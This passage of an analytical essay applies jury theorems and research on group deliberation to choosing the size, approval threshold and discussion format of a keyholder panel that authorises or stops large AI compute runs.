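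*Decision accuracy in complex environments is often maximized by small group sizes* (Kao and Couzin, 2014) reaches similar conclusions about animals. It models a group that chooses by majority vote between two options, such as two patches of food. Each animal relies with probability w on a cue that it samples independently, which is right with probability r, and otherwise on a cue that the whole group shares. As the group grows, its accuracy is guaranteed to approach 100% only if w is above 1/(2r). This limit is equivalent to the one on copying an opinion leader. A very large group can be only as accurate as the shared cue even if most of its members ignore that cue.

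Suppose each keyholder relies on their own investigation 60% of the time, just short of the 62.5% limit, and on the operator's report otherwise. Their own investigation is right with probability 0.8 and the report with probability 0.7. One keyholder is then right with probability 0.76, and a panel of nine with probability 0.834. Accuracy falls to 0.803 with 101 keyholders and approaches 0.7 only with thousands, so falling short of the limit would hardly matter for a panel of nine.

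Kao and Couzin also asked how often large groups would be infallible if each cue's reliability were equally likely to be anywhere between one half and one. Large groups would be infallible in 50% of environments if animals always used the more reliable cue, in 18% if they used each cue in proportion to its reliability, and in none if they chose between the cues at random. These are percentages of mathematically possible environments, so they don't show how common such environments actually are.

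Their second model has one cue whose reliability rises or falls for the whole group at once, as when a current disturbs a smell in the water. This is again the model of easy and difficult tasks, but across the environments they considered, the best group size was usually either one or unlimited. Mid-sized groups do well with Galesic's figures because experts in those four fields are very accurate on easy tasks and only moderately inaccurate on difficult ones. A designer should check whether keyholders' results show the same pattern before concluding that seven keyholders are better than fifteen.

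Galesic notes that when groups average numerical estimates instead of voting, a larger group will always have a smaller error if its members are diverse, although Clemen and Winkler showed in 1985 that correlation limits the improvement. The psychologist Robin Hogarth found in 1978 that, under certain constraints on the correlation between members' judgments, accuracy rises with group size but improves little beyond eight to twelve members. Large groups are therefore a poor use of people according to the older research, and according to the newer research they can also be slightly less accurate when they vote yes or no.

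### Weaker members and less effort

All these calculations assume that new keyholders are as competent as the existing ones. A designer who appoints the best candidates first will find that later ones are weaker. Suppose two newcomers of competence r join a group of independent voters of competence p. As in Grossi's proof, they matter only after a one-vote margin, and among such close votes, correct and wrong majorities occur in the ratio p to 1 − p. The newcomers rescue a wrong majority with probability r² and spoil a correct one with probability (1 − r)². They therefore help only if

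r/(1 − r) > √[p/(1 − p)]

Newcomers need a competence of at least 0.634 if the existing members have a competence of 0.75, and at least 0.75 if the existing members have a competence of 0.9. These minimums don't depend on the group's size.

Romaniega Sancho (2021), in *On the Probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, gives an example with five independent voters: two experts who are each right with probability 0.9, and three others who are each right with probability 0.6. A majority vote is right with probability 0.877, which is worse than either expert alone. Giving each expert three votes raises this to 0.927, because the others then decide only when the experts disagree. The drawback for a veto is that the two experts would hold six of the nine votes, so an attacker would need to capture only two people instead of three.

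Each member's competence may also fall if all the members must share a fixed budget. Arrhenius and Markström model this by dividing a fixed amount of working time equally among the members. Each member starts at a competence of one half and improves in proportion to the time they spend. If one analyst could reach 0.8 with the whole budget, three analysts would reach only 0.6 each, and their majority would be right with probability 0.648. Nine would reach 0.533 each, and their majority would be right with probability 0.582.

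Under these assumptions, larger groups do better only if their members learn faster than a person working alone, for example by teaching each other or dividing up the research. Members of a group of three have to learn more than twice as fast, and members of a group of seven more than three times as fast. The conclusion changes if extra time stops helping. If nobody can get above a competence of two thirds, a majority of three still reaches 0.741 with enough time. It also changes if the limit is a deadline and the designer can pay everyone to work until then. In that case, a single expert would have to learn about 2.2 times as fast as each of seven ordinary members to outperform the group. Having several keyholders therefore makes more sense for compute requests with a short deadline than for those with a tight budget.

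Members of larger groups can also have less reason to work carefully. Mukhopadhaya (2003) and Persico (2004) analysed committees whose members choose how much effort to put into gathering information. One member's careful work changes the outcome only when the others are evenly split, which becomes rarer as the group grows. Mukhopadhaya concluded that a larger jury can make worse decisions for this reason.

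Adding keyholders can give each one less reason to study a file carefully. Suppose a keyholder is right with probability 0.8 after studying a file and 0.6 after skimming it, and that errors are otherwise independent. If everyone else studies the file, a keyholder who studies it instead of skimming raises the group's accuracy by 3.1 percentage points in a panel of five, but only 0.9 in a panel of nine. Suppose also that each keyholder thinks studying is worthwhile only if it adds at least two points. Panels of three and five will then study every file. In larger panels, if everyone behaves alike, each member will skim just often enough that studying adds exactly two points.

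| Keyholders | Share of files each one studies | Accuracy | Accuracy if all studied every file |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 0.896 | 0.896 |
| 5 | 100% | 0.942 | 0.942 |
| 7 | 91% | 0.955 | 0.967 |
| 9 | 68% | 0.939 | 0.980 |
| 11 | 51% | 0.925 | 0.988 |

Nine keyholders are then slightly less accurate than five. The two-point requirement is invented, and keyholders who take pride in their work or have to defend each vote may study every file anyway. But some experimental evidence suggests the temptation is real. *An Experimental Study of Team Size and Performance on a Complex Task* compared 47 teams of 1 to 32 people on an online crisis-mapping task. People in teams put in less effort overall than people working independently. This doesn't prove that the teams did worse, since teammates can also help each other. Mapping is also quite different from voting on a request.

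### The case for more keyholders

Pivato's theorem shows that large groups still find the truth if the average covariance between voters approaches zero as the group grows. This is compatible with the case for small groups, which has different assumptions. For a majority vote on a yes-or-no question, Pivato requires each voter to be more likely right than wrong by some minimum margin, whichever answer is true. A source of error that affects everyone, like Kao and Couzin's shared cue, also violates his covariance condition.

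Both situations could arise when a panel grows by adding institutions. Suppose each institution supplies three keyholders, whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 with each other and zero with everyone else's. The average correlation is then 1/(n − 1), which approaches zero as n grows, and the effective number of keyholders is always half the actual number. Ninety-nine keyholders would count as 49.5 independent ones. But if the errors of keyholders at different institutions have a correlation of even 0.1, the effective number can never reach 10. Pivato's theorem is therefore a good reason to find institutions with unrelated sources of error, though a field as small as AI compute probably doesn't have thirty of them.

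Pivato, like Peleg and Zamir, allows average competence to fall slowly as a group grows. This answers part of the worry about weaker members, but only for very large groups. A panel of nine can easily be less accurate than a panel of five, even if a panel of a million would be nearly perfect.

Guarding against absences and attacks is a stronger reason to appoint more keyholders than improving accuracy. Suppose a decision needs votes from more than half of all keyholders. If each keyholder is unavailable 10% of the time, too few will sometimes be present to act. If an attacker has a 5% chance of capturing each keyholder, the attacker will sometimes control a majority. The table assumes that absences are independent of one another and that captures are too.

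| Keyholders | Too few available for a majority | Majority captured |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.8% | 0.73% |
| 5 | 0.86% | 0.12% |
| 7 | 0.27% | 0.02% |
| 9 | 0.09% | 0.003% |

At a correlation of 0.2, going from five keyholders to nine adds only two percentage points of accuracy, but it makes a majority about ten times less likely to be missing and about 35 times less likely to be captured. Most of this benefit disappears if the new keyholders share an employer, a government or a time zone with the old ones. Larger panels are also more likely to leak. If each keyholder has a 5% chance of leaking a confidential file, the chance of at least one leak is 23% with five keyholders and 37% with nine.

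Legitimacy is another reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes between the view that excluding people from a decision is unfair even if they are incompetent, and the view that it is acceptable only if their incompetence can be established to a high standard. David Estlund defends a version of the second view, arguing that nobody can identify the most competent citizens beyond reasonable doubt, so those left out could rightly object to being ruled by those chosen. A government whose citizens would bear the risks of a large training run could make the same objection to a panel of five engineers from other countries. The Santa Fe Institute quotes Galesic as saying that her own conclusion does not count against national referendums, because many political choices have no right answer and everyone's opinion should be taken into account.

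If legitimacy requires a panel larger than the most accurate size, the designer can divide it into teams. *Modular structure within groups causes information loss but can improve decision accuracy* reports that subgroups make a large group decide as if it were smaller, which can help when members share a correlated cue. When fifteen of the keyholders with a competence of 0.85 on most requests and 0.35 on the rest vote as one body, they are right with probability 0.822. If they instead form five teams of three and the majority of the teams' majorities decides, the probability rises to 0.826. The gain is tiny, and an attacker could then control the outcome by capturing six people, two in each of three teams, instead of eight.

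### From estimates to a range

A designer can combine these results using the following procedure. It gives a range for the number of keyholders because the estimates are too rough to support a single figure.

1. Estimate competence and correlation from test requests, separately for legitimate and illegitimate ones, with a low and a high value for each. If keyholders are usually wrong about illegitimate requests, improve their evidence before considering the number of seats.
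2. List the institutions that could supply keyholders, and group together those that share a funder, a government or a main source of evidence. Fill seats from different groups first.
3. Calculate accuracy for three, five, seven and more keyholders under the beta model. If most keyholders got the same test requests wrong, repeat the calculation with easy and difficult requests.
4. Choose the smallest gain that would justify two more salaries, and stop adding pairs when the next one would bring less.
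5. Find the smallest panel for which the risks of absence and capture are tolerable. If it is larger than the size from step 4, use it instead.
6. Check in trials that members of the larger panels still study the files.

If competence is 0.75 and each extra pair of keyholders must add at least one percentage point, the calculation in step 4 stops at these sizes.

| Assumption about errors | Last size worth reaching |
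|---|---|
| Independent | 13 |
| Correlation 0.1 | 9 |
| Correlation 0.2 | 7 |
| Correlation 0.4 | 3 |
| Competence 0.85 on 80% of requests, 0.35 on the rest | 5 |

If the designer also wants a majority to be available at least 99% of the time, three keyholders are too few and five are enough. The procedure therefore gives a range of five to nine for a correlation between 0.1 and 0.4. Requiring a gain of two points instead of one would lower the top of the range to five, so the designer should choose the required gain before looking at the results.

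The range assumes that keyholders are equally competent and vote without discussing the request, and that absences and captures are independent. It also assumes that a simple majority decides, and that wrongly approving a request is as harmful as wrongly blocking one. That last assumption is the least realistic for a compute veto. A panel that requires four approvals out of five will wrongly approve far fewer requests, and wrongly block far more, than one that requires three.

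## Choosing how many keyholders must agree

With permission keys and a k-of-n threshold, the group authorizes an illegitimate request when at least k keyholders approve it, and refuses a legitimate one when at least n − k + 1 withhold approval. The best k depends on how much worse one of these errors is than the other.

Criminal courts face the same choice. *Feddersen and Pesendorfer meet Ellsberg*, a paper on jury voting, starts from the maxim of the English jurist William Blackstone that convicting the innocent is worse than acquitting the guilty. Anyone who accepts this maxim has a reason to require more votes for a conviction, even if the jury then makes more mistakes overall. The same reasoning favours a high threshold for authorizing compute if an illegitimate run could be disastrous and a refusal only causes delay.

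### A deception that wins every approval

Suppose that 2% of illegitimate requests come with a deception so good that every keyholder approves. For the other 98%, each keyholder wrongly approves with probability 0.1, independently of the rest. Each keyholder wrongly refuses a legitimate request with probability 0.05, also independently. If everyone must approve, then

Wrongful authorization = 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.1ⁿ

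Wrongful refusal = 1 − 0.95ⁿ

| Keyholders, all of whom must approve | Wrongful authorization | Wrongful refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.118 | 0.050 |
| 3 | 0.021 | 0.143 |
| 5 | 0.020 | 0.226 |
| 7 | 0.020 | 0.302 |
| 9 | 0.020 | 0.370 |

The second and third keyholders remove nearly all of the risk that unanimity can remove. Going from three keyholders to nine lowers wrongful authorization by only 0.1 percentage points and raises wrongful refusal by 23 points. The remaining 2% risk comes from the deception, and adding keyholders does not reduce it.

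A panel of seven that needs four approvals authorizes an illegitimate request with probability 0.023 and refuses a legitimate one with probability 0.0002. It authorizes slightly more illegitimate requests than a panel of three that must be unanimous, but refuses about 1/700 as many legitimate ones.

The result changes if the deception is imperfect. In the third column below, it fools each keyholder independently with probability 0.8 instead of fooling them all.

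| Approvals needed out of seven | Wrongful authorization, deception fools everyone | Wrongful authorization, deception fools each with probability 0.8 | Wrongful refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0227 | 0.0220 | 0.0002 |
| 5 | 0.0202 | 0.0172 | 0.0038 |
| 6 | 0.0200 | 0.0115 | 0.0444 |
| 7 | 0.0200 | 0.0042 | 0.3017 |

A high threshold is more useful when keyholders have separate evidence, because requiring unanimity helps only if some keyholder might notice the deception and object. If the deception fools everyone, there is almost no reason to require more than five approvals. If each keyholder has a one-in-five chance of noticing it, requiring unanimity cuts wrongful authorization to a quarter of its level with five approvals.

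To turn these rates into a choice, let g be the share of requests that are illegitimate and L the harm of a wrongful authorization divided by the harm of a wrongful refusal. Raising the threshold from k to k + 1 changes the outcome only for requests that get exactly k approvals. It is worthwhile if

g · L · P(exactly k approve an illegitimate request) > (1 − g) · P(exactly k approve a legitimate request)

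Suppose one request in twenty is illegitimate. The next table gives the value of L above which each step up is justified.

| Change in threshold, seven keyholders | Deception fools everyone | Deception fools each with probability 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| From 4 to 5 | 27 | 14 |
| From 5 to 6 | about 4,600 | 136 |
| From 6 to 7 | about 790,000 | 665 |

A designer who thinks one illegitimate run would do a thousand times as much harm as one mistaken refusal should therefore require five approvals in the first case and all seven in the second. The estimate of L can be very rough, since five is the best threshold in the first case for any L from 27 to about 4,600. The estimate of how many keyholders a good deception would fool matters more.

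A dishonest operator would also adapt to the threshold. *Information design for weighted voting* (Kerman and Tenev, 2024) studies a sender who wants a proposal to pass and sends each voter a private message. The messages depend on the truth and can be correlated, and some voters have more votes than others. An operator who writes a separate briefing for each keyholder is in the same position and needs to fool only k of them. The surest defence is to lower the 2% chance of a deception that fools every keyholder. If better evidence halved it, the five-of-seven panel would wrongly authorize with probability 0.010 instead of 0.020. Changing the threshold could not achieve this, because such a deception gets past any number of keyholders.

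### Shared false alarms

Wrongful refusals can be correlated too. A faulty monitoring tool might warn every keyholder about an innocent run, or their shared AI adviser might misread it. Suppose such a false alarm makes everyone refuse 1% of legitimate requests. Each keyholder still refuses 5% of legitimate requests overall, so each refuses slightly less often in the remaining cases. The error correlation on legitimate requests is then 0.19.

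| Approvals needed out of seven | Wrongful refusal, independent | Wrongful refusal, shared false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0002 | 0.0101 |
| 5 | 0.0038 | 0.0120 |
| 6 | 0.0444 | 0.0396 |
| 7 | 0.3017 | 0.2583 |

At a threshold of four, the false alarm makes wrongful refusal about fifty times more common, because four keyholders would almost never refuse the same legitimate request by coincidence. Under unanimity, it makes wrongful refusal rarer. One refusal is enough to block a request, so fewer legitimate requests are blocked when the refusals fall on the same ones.

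### The correlation-robust quota

Kaniovski and Zaigraev (2009), in *Optimal Jury Design For Homogeneous Juries With Correlated Votes*, studied voters with equal competence and equal pairwise correlations. They found a "correlation-robust" quota, a number of correct votes at which the chance of a correct verdict does not depend on the correlation. Positive correlation lowers that chance if the rule requires fewer correct votes than this quota and raises it if the rule requires more.

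The result belongs to Bahadur's pairs-only model. Adding up the probabilities that Kaniovski gives for that model shows where the quota lies. Let b(j) be the chance that exactly j of n − 2 independent voters are right. Then the chance that at least k of n voters are right equals its value for independent voters plus

ρ · [n(n − 1)/2] · p(1 − p) · [b(k − 2) − b(k − 1)]

The last bracket is zero when k = 1 + p(n − 1), negative when k is smaller and positive when k is larger. For five voters of competence 0.75, it is zero at a quota of four. The table also includes the beta model used earlier to choose the panel's size.

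| Correct votes needed out of five | Independent | Correlation 0.2, Bahadur's model | Correlation 0.2, beta model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.896 | 0.791 | 0.821 |
| 4 | 0.633 | 0.633 | 0.643 |
| 5 | 0.237 | 0.396 | 0.375 |

When four votes are required, correlation hardly matters in either model, but four is a poor choice here because the group is right less often than under simple majority, and less often than one voter alone. Kaniovski and Zaigraev point out that a simple majority can be less accurate than one juror, and that the correlation-robust rule can be less accurate than a simple majority. If a correct verdict needs every vote to be right, the group is always less accurate than a single juror, because all five can't be right more often than any one of them is.

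*A note on the probability of at least k successes* extends the analysis to experts of unequal competence and gives conditions under which correlation helps or harms. It concludes that a designer can choose a k for which positive correlation improves the group's decisions. Such a rule can still be much less accurate than one that correlation harms. In the table above, correlation helps unanimity, but unanimity is still the worst of the three rules.

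When the quota is applied to a veto, the number of correct votes needed depends on the kind of request. A legitimate request needs k correct approvals to pass, while stopping an illegitimate one takes n − k + 1 correct refusals. In the shared-deception example, keyholders are right about legitimate requests with probability 0.95 and about illegitimate ones with probability 0.88, so for seven keyholders the quotas are 6.7 approvals and 6.3 refusals. Under Bahadur's model, positive correlation makes both errors more common at every threshold from two to six. Under unanimity, it reduces wrongful refusal but raises wrongful authorization. Correlation can't reduce both errors at any threshold, as long as the two probabilities of being right add up to more than one.

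The exact quota also depends on the model of correlation. With six approvals needed out of seven, the shared false alarm lowered the rate of wrongful refusal from 0.044 to 0.040, but Bahadur's model, with the same competence and the same correlation of 0.19, raises it to 0.154. A designer who has measured only pairwise correlations cannot tell which figure is more accurate, and is safer choosing a threshold based on the two error rates and how much harm each error does.

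### The same panel with stop keys

Stop keys reverse the effect of the threshold. Wrongful authorization now means leaving an illegitimate run going, which happens when fewer than k keyholders use their keys. If all must agree to stop, one mistaken keyholder can keep an illegitimate run going. With the original figures, the chance of this error is 0.118 with one keyholder, 0.286 with three and 0.531 with seven. The chance of a wrongful stop falls to about one in 8,000 with three keyholders.

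If everyone responds, a stop threshold of k is equivalent to a permission threshold of n − k + 1. Three of seven stop keys therefore give the same error rates as five of seven permission keys, 0.0202 and 0.0038. The two arrangements give different results when keyholders fail to respond. In the next table, each of the seven keyholders is independently absent 10% of the time.

| Rule | Wrongful authorization | Wrongful refusal |
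|---|---|---|
| Five of seven permission keys | 0.0196 | 0.068 |
| Four of seven permission keys | 0.0217 | 0.011 |
| Three of seven stop keys | 0.0236 | 0.003 |

Absences make the five-of-seven permission rule refuse about eighteen times as many legitimate requests, but barely change how often it authorizes illegitimate ones. Requiring four approvals instead prevents most of the extra refusals. With stop keys, absences mainly allow more illegitimate runs to continue, though the effect is small here because at least three of the seven keyholders are nearly always present and alert. But an attacker who could cut the keyholders' communications would prevent all of them from using their stop keys.

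A drawback of the low stop threshold is that three captured keyholders could halt any legitimate run, whereas authorizing an illegitimate one by capture alone would take five.

### Voting as if decisive

All these calculations assume that keyholders vote sincerely, approving when their own reading of the evidence favours approval. Peleg and Zamir make the same assumption in their theorem for dependent votes. In 1996 the political scientists David Austen-Smith and Jeffrey Banks pointed out that sincere voting can be irrational, even for people who all want the correct outcome.

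A vote matters only when it would change the result, so a voter who cares about the outcome should ask what would be true in that case. Under a unanimity rule, a keyholder's approval changes the result only if everyone else approves. If the others vote sincerely, they must all have found the evidence favourable. Her own doubt then looks like a mistake, so she approves despite it. If everyone reasons this way, each approval is much weaker evidence than it appears to be.

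Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, used this reasoning to argue against unanimous jury verdicts. In their model each juror receives a private signal, a clue that is right with probability p. Translated to permission keys, suppose that legitimate and illegitimate requests are equally common and the two errors equally harmful. Keyholders with favourable signals always approve, and those with unfavourable signals approve anyway with probability σ. In equilibrium, a doubting keyholder must be indifferent between approving and refusing. Her own signal favours refusal by p to 1 − p, and the approvals of the n − 1 others must exactly balance it. This gives

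[(1 − p) + pσ] / [p + (1 − p)σ] = [(1 − p)/p]^(1/(n − 1))

The numerator on the left is the chance that a keyholder approves an illegitimate request, and the denominator is the chance that they approve a legitimate one. If p is 0.7, σ is 0.31 with three keyholders and 0.65 with six.

| Keyholders, all of whom must approve | Wrongful authorization, sincere | Wrongful authorization, strategic | Wrongful refusal, sincere | Wrongful refusal, strategic |
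|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.027 | 0.141 | 0.657 | 0.499 |
| 6 | 0.001 | 0.186 | 0.882 | 0.485 |
| 12 | 0.000 | 0.207 | 0.986 | 0.478 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.227 | 1 | 0.470 |

With strategic voters, adding keyholders makes wrongful authorization more common, and the rate approaches 23% instead of zero. *Feddersen and Pesendorfer meet Ellsberg* calls the failure to approach zero the "Jury Paradox". Wrongful refusal stays close to one half. A simple majority of seven sincere keyholders would make each error with probability 0.126. That is lower than every error rate for unanimity in the table, except the rates of wrongful authorization by sincere voters.

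This objection is serious against unanimity but much weaker against a well-chosen threshold. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich (2002) proved that when voters share a goal but differ in ability, sincere voting is rational only if no other k-of-n threshold would do better with sincere voters.

For the earlier panel of seven, when the deception fools everyone, five approvals is the best threshold if a wrongful authorization is between 27 and about 4,600 times as harmful as a wrongful refusal. Suppose six of the keyholders vote sincerely. The seventh keyholder's vote is decisive when exactly four of them approve. In that case, she should refuse if she has doubts and the harm ratio is above 27, and approve if she has none and the ratio is below about 4,600. These are the same limits, so under the best threshold she has no reason to vote against her own judgment. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich add that the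 condition is not sufficient, so a panel of unequal ability may give some members a reason to vote strategically even under its best threshold.

Shared evidence weakens the strategic argument further. Suppose unanimity is required and one of the seven keyholders has doubts. If the deception always fools everybody, her doubts rule it out, and the other six keyholders' independent approvals outweigh her doubts by about 42,000 to one. If the deception fools each keyholder with probability 0.8, the approvals outweigh her doubts by only 35 to one, because all six colleagues may have believed the same forged log. In that case, if one request in twenty is illegitimate, she should refuse whenever a wrongful authorization is more than 665 times as harmful as a wrongful refusal. Feddersen and Pesendorfer's jurors have independent signals, so each has far more reason to trust the others than a keyholder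 with a shared file does.

### Retrials and discussion

In Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model, a single vote to acquit acquits the defendant. Real juries that require unanimity usually require it for either verdict, so a divided jury leads to a mistrial. In *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997, journal version 2000), Peter Coughlan added mistrials to the model and, separately, communication between jurors. He identified general conditions under which sincere voting is an equilibrium, and showed that unanimity then produces fewer errors than any other rule.

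A mistrial rule changes the keyholders' incentives. Suppose three keyholders each have a signal that is right 70% of the time. Unanimous approval authorizes the request, unanimous refusal rejects it, and a split vote is a mistrial, which leads to a new review with fresh signals. If everyone votes sincerely, a review ends in a correct decision with probability 0.343 and a wrong one with probability 0.027, so the final decision is right with probability 0.343/0.370, or 0.927. If a keyholder's signal favors refusal and she knows that the other two approve, joining them would be right only 70% of the time. Refusing leads to a new review, which will be right 93% of the time, so she has a good reason to vote sincerely unless delay is very harmful.

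A simple majority of these three would be right with probability 0.784, a large gain in accuracy, but the average request would need 2.7 reviews. Each new review also needs new evidence. If the keyholders look at the same forged log again, it will fool them as often as before, and repeated reviews will only weaken the honest objections.

Communication affects strategic voting more directly. Feddersen acknowledged in Kellogg Insight's *Judging the Jury Vote* that his model leaves out deliberation, and that if people shared everything they knew before voting, the voting rule would not matter. Keyholders would then have nothing left to infer from one another's votes. In 2007 the economists Dino Gerardi and Leeat Yariv proved more generally that when a group of n people can talk freely before voting, every threshold from two to n − 1 allows the same set of equilibrium outcomes.

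Their proof relies on people being able to agree in discussion to vote together. If all seven keyholders plan to approve and the threshold is five, no keyholder can change the result alone, so none has a reason to break the agreement. The same holds at thresholds of two, three, four and six. The exceptions are a threshold of seven, where one refusal changes the outcome, and a threshold of one.

The choice of threshold between two and n − 1 can still matter. The theorem describes which outcomes are possible in equilibrium, not which one a real panel would reach. It also applies only to votes that people cast freely to further their own aims, not to stolen keys. A thief with four stolen keys can authorize a run under a four-of-seven rule but not under a five-of-seven rule, whatever the panel discussed. Feddersen told Kellogg Insight that unanimity did not seem to promote discussion as well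 as some people had thought.

Angere, Olsson and Genot simulated juries that deliberate and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, and scored them with a measure that accounts for the asymmetries in jury voting. They advise against requiring more than a simple majority, and find little value in more than 12 to 15 jurors. Their advice on majorities fits the shared-deception example only if a wrongful authorization is less than 27 times as harmful as a wrongful refusal. Many designers of a compute veto would put the ratio higher, and for them a threshold of five or six out of seven would be better than four.

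### Experiments on strategic voting

Whether keyholders would reason as if their own votes were decisive is an empirical question. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey, 2000) tested jury-like voting in groups of three or six people, who needed either a majority or unanimity to "convict". Some groups deliberated before voting. Each person received a private clue that was right 70% of the time. Under majority rule most people followed their clue, but under unanimity a large fraction voted to convict when their clue pointed to innocence.

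Without deliberation, 36% of people with innocent clues voted to convict in groups of three that needed unanimity to convict, and 48% did in groups of six. The theory predicts 31% and 65%. People therefore voted strategically, and more often in the larger groups, but the increase was about a third of the predicted one.

That shortfall reverses the predicted effect of group size. The theory predicts that a group of three would convict an innocent defendant 14% of the time and a group of six 19% of the time. At the observed rates, and assuming everyone with a guilty clue votes to convict, the figures are 17% and 7%. Larger unanimous groups are then safer, as intuition suggests, but still far less safe than if everyone voted sincerely. Six sincere voters would convict an innocent defendant less than once in a thousand trials.

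People in these experiments knew exactly how reliable their clues were, but keyholders would not. Li and Suzuki (2015), in *Jury Voting without Objective Probability*, compared voting under majority and unanimity without stating the probabilities. Their subjects still voted strategically, as in the earlier experiments. Keyholders may therefore vote strategically rather than sincerely, even when nobody can calculate the odds.

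Keyholders may also sign one after another, with later signers able to see who has already approved. Dekel and Piccione showed that the equilibrium of a simultaneous vote can also arise in a sequential one. *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting* suggests that a juror who sees earlier votes contradict her own information will be more aware that her vote could be decisive. When approval must be unanimous, a keyholder who sees that everyone else has signed knows that her vote will decide the outcome, and her doubts may be the only sign that the others have been deceived.

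## Arranging the deliberation

If keyholders told each other everything they knew before voting, the panel would act on all of its evidence, and they would have no reason to vote against their own judgment, whatever the threshold. But in real discussions, people mostly repeat what everyone already knows and tend to agree with whoever seems most sure. A discussion can make each keyholder more competent and still make the panel less accurate, because it gives their errors a common cause.

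### When sharing evidence helps

*Deliberation and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2022) treats a discussion as an exchange of evidence. Each person starts with some evidence, shares each piece with some probability, and takes in what others share with some probability. Everyone then adds up the evidence they hold and votes for the answer it favours.

Suppose nine keyholders each have one clue that nobody else has. A clue is a number, positive if it points to the right answer and negative if it points to the wrong one, and its size is its strength. Clues follow a normal distribution with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, so a keyholder who relies on one clue is right with probability 0.69. The table shows what happens when some keyholders share their clues with the whole panel and the rest keep quiet.

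| Keyholders who share their clue | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.890 |
| 1 | 0.797 |
| 3 | 0.826 |
| 5 | 0.868 |
| 7 | 0.907 |
| 9 | 0.933 |

A full exchange is the best outcome, but a discussion in which only one person contributes is much worse than no discussion. The competence of each of the eight listeners rises from 0.69 to 0.76 because each now has two clues instead of one. But any two listeners' errors now have a correlation of 0.31. The shared clue affects all nine votes while every other clue affects only one, so the panel gives the shared clue far too much weight. Discussion is better than no discussion here only if at least seven of the nine keyholders share what they know.

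Dietrich and Spiekermann consider it artificial to start from entirely separate evidence, since people rarely hold it. But a designer who gives each keyholder a separate file to raise the panel's maximum accuracy creates this situation on purpose. Such a panel needs to discuss the evidence thoroughly or not at all.

Discussion is more likely to help when the keyholders' evidence overlaps unevenly. Some keyholders then know much more than others, but a majority vote counts them all equally. Some facts also matter only in combination, and perhaps nobody has them all. Sharing evidence reduces both problems. It made the majority more accurate in most of Dietrich and Spiekermann's simulations, which usually had nine people and five sources of evidence.

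They found that discussion did harm in four situations: when people's evidence was entirely separate, when people shared very little but readily absorbed whatever they heard, when some evidence was much easier to share than the rest, and when some was much easier to absorb. For example, a striking chart can crowd out a small inconsistency in a power log, even if the inconsistency is better evidence. In all four situations, the group became less accurate because it gave too much weight to whatever had spread most widely.

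They advise that everyone share a substantial part of what they know and that no piece of evidence be easier to introduce than another. They don't insist that everyone contribute equally, so an expert may say more. Their claim that such discussions help in any plausible setting is a conjecture based on simulations.

They prove that the accuracy ceiling remains after discussion. With five sources as reliable as the clues above, the ceiling is 0.868. Without discussion, their theorem guarantees that a growing group approaches this ceiling only when each member has more than an 87% chance of already holding each source. With discussion, a 20% chance is enough, provided that members keep sharing and take in 85% of what they hear.

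Discussion also can't supply evidence that none of the keyholders has. If each of nine keyholders independently has a given source with probability 0.2, there is a 13% chance that none of them has it.

### Whether discussion destroys independence

In their handbook chapter, Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that a jury theorem can still apply to people who talk to each other. They cite the philosophers John Rawls and Elizabeth Anderson for the older worry that discussion stops people from making independent errors, and reply that this worry rests on the wrong kind of independence. Whatever people exchange in a discussion becomes part of their common evidence. Once that evidence is held fixed, their remaining errors can be as independent as before, and each person is better informed.

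This reply is correct, but discussion can still do harm by lowering the keyholders' competence. In the example with nine clues, each keyholder who votes on her own clue is more often right than wrong, whichever answer is true, so a very large panel would be almost infallible. If one keyholder shares her clue, the listeners' errors are still independent among requests where that clue is the same. But 16% of the time, the shared clue is so misleading that it turns an easy problem into a difficult one, where each listener is more likely to be wrong than right. The accuracy of a very large panel would therefore approach only 0.84.

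The reply also requires that the votes themselves don't influence each other, as in a secret ballot. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, discussion should generally improve people's judgment, but groups sometimes spread misleading evidence or follow a bad leader. How often this happens is an empirical question.

### What groups talk about

In 1985, the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus tested whether groups discover information that only some of their members have. Groups of four students chose among three candidates for student body president, one of whom was clearly the best given all the information. When every member had all the information, 83% of the groups chose that candidate. In other groups, each member saw only some of the candidate's good points, although the members together had all of them. Fewer than a quarter of these groups chose the best candidate.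 Discussion could have corrected the members' first impressions, but they mainly discussed information they all already had.

Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile. In 2012 Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod published a meta-analysis of 65 studies of it, covering 3,189 groups. Groups with a hidden profile were about eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups whose members all had full information. They did better when they brought up a larger share of the evidence that only one member held. Meeting through a computer instead of in person made no difference, which is encouraging for keyholders in different countries.

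Groups probably fail less often in ordinary discussions than in hidden-profile experiments, where the experimenters arrange the evidence so that most members start with the wrong answer. But a dishonest operator could arrange the evidence in the same way by briefing each keyholder separately.

### Experiments on estimates

Most experiments on social influence ask people to estimate quantities. Lorenz and colleagues (2011) asked 144 students in Zurich six questions about geography and crime statistics. The students worked in groups of twelve and answered each question five times. Between rounds, some saw the group's average, some saw everyone's estimates, and some saw neither. When students saw either one, their estimates converged and they became more confident, but the group's accuracy did not improve correspondingly.

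Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) argued that a group's accuracy depends on how influence is distributed among its members. They placed 1,360 people in online groups of 40. When everyone had equal influence, the average estimate became more accurate as people revised their answers. When one person was visible to all the others, the average moved toward that person's estimate, so its accuracy depended on whether that movement was toward the truth.

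Navajas and colleagues (2018) asked a live audience of 5,180 people in Buenos Aires general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. People first answered alone, then agreed on answers in groups of five. The average of only four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of thousands of individual answers. This is good evidence for holding several small discussions, though nobody in the audience had a reason to deceive the others.

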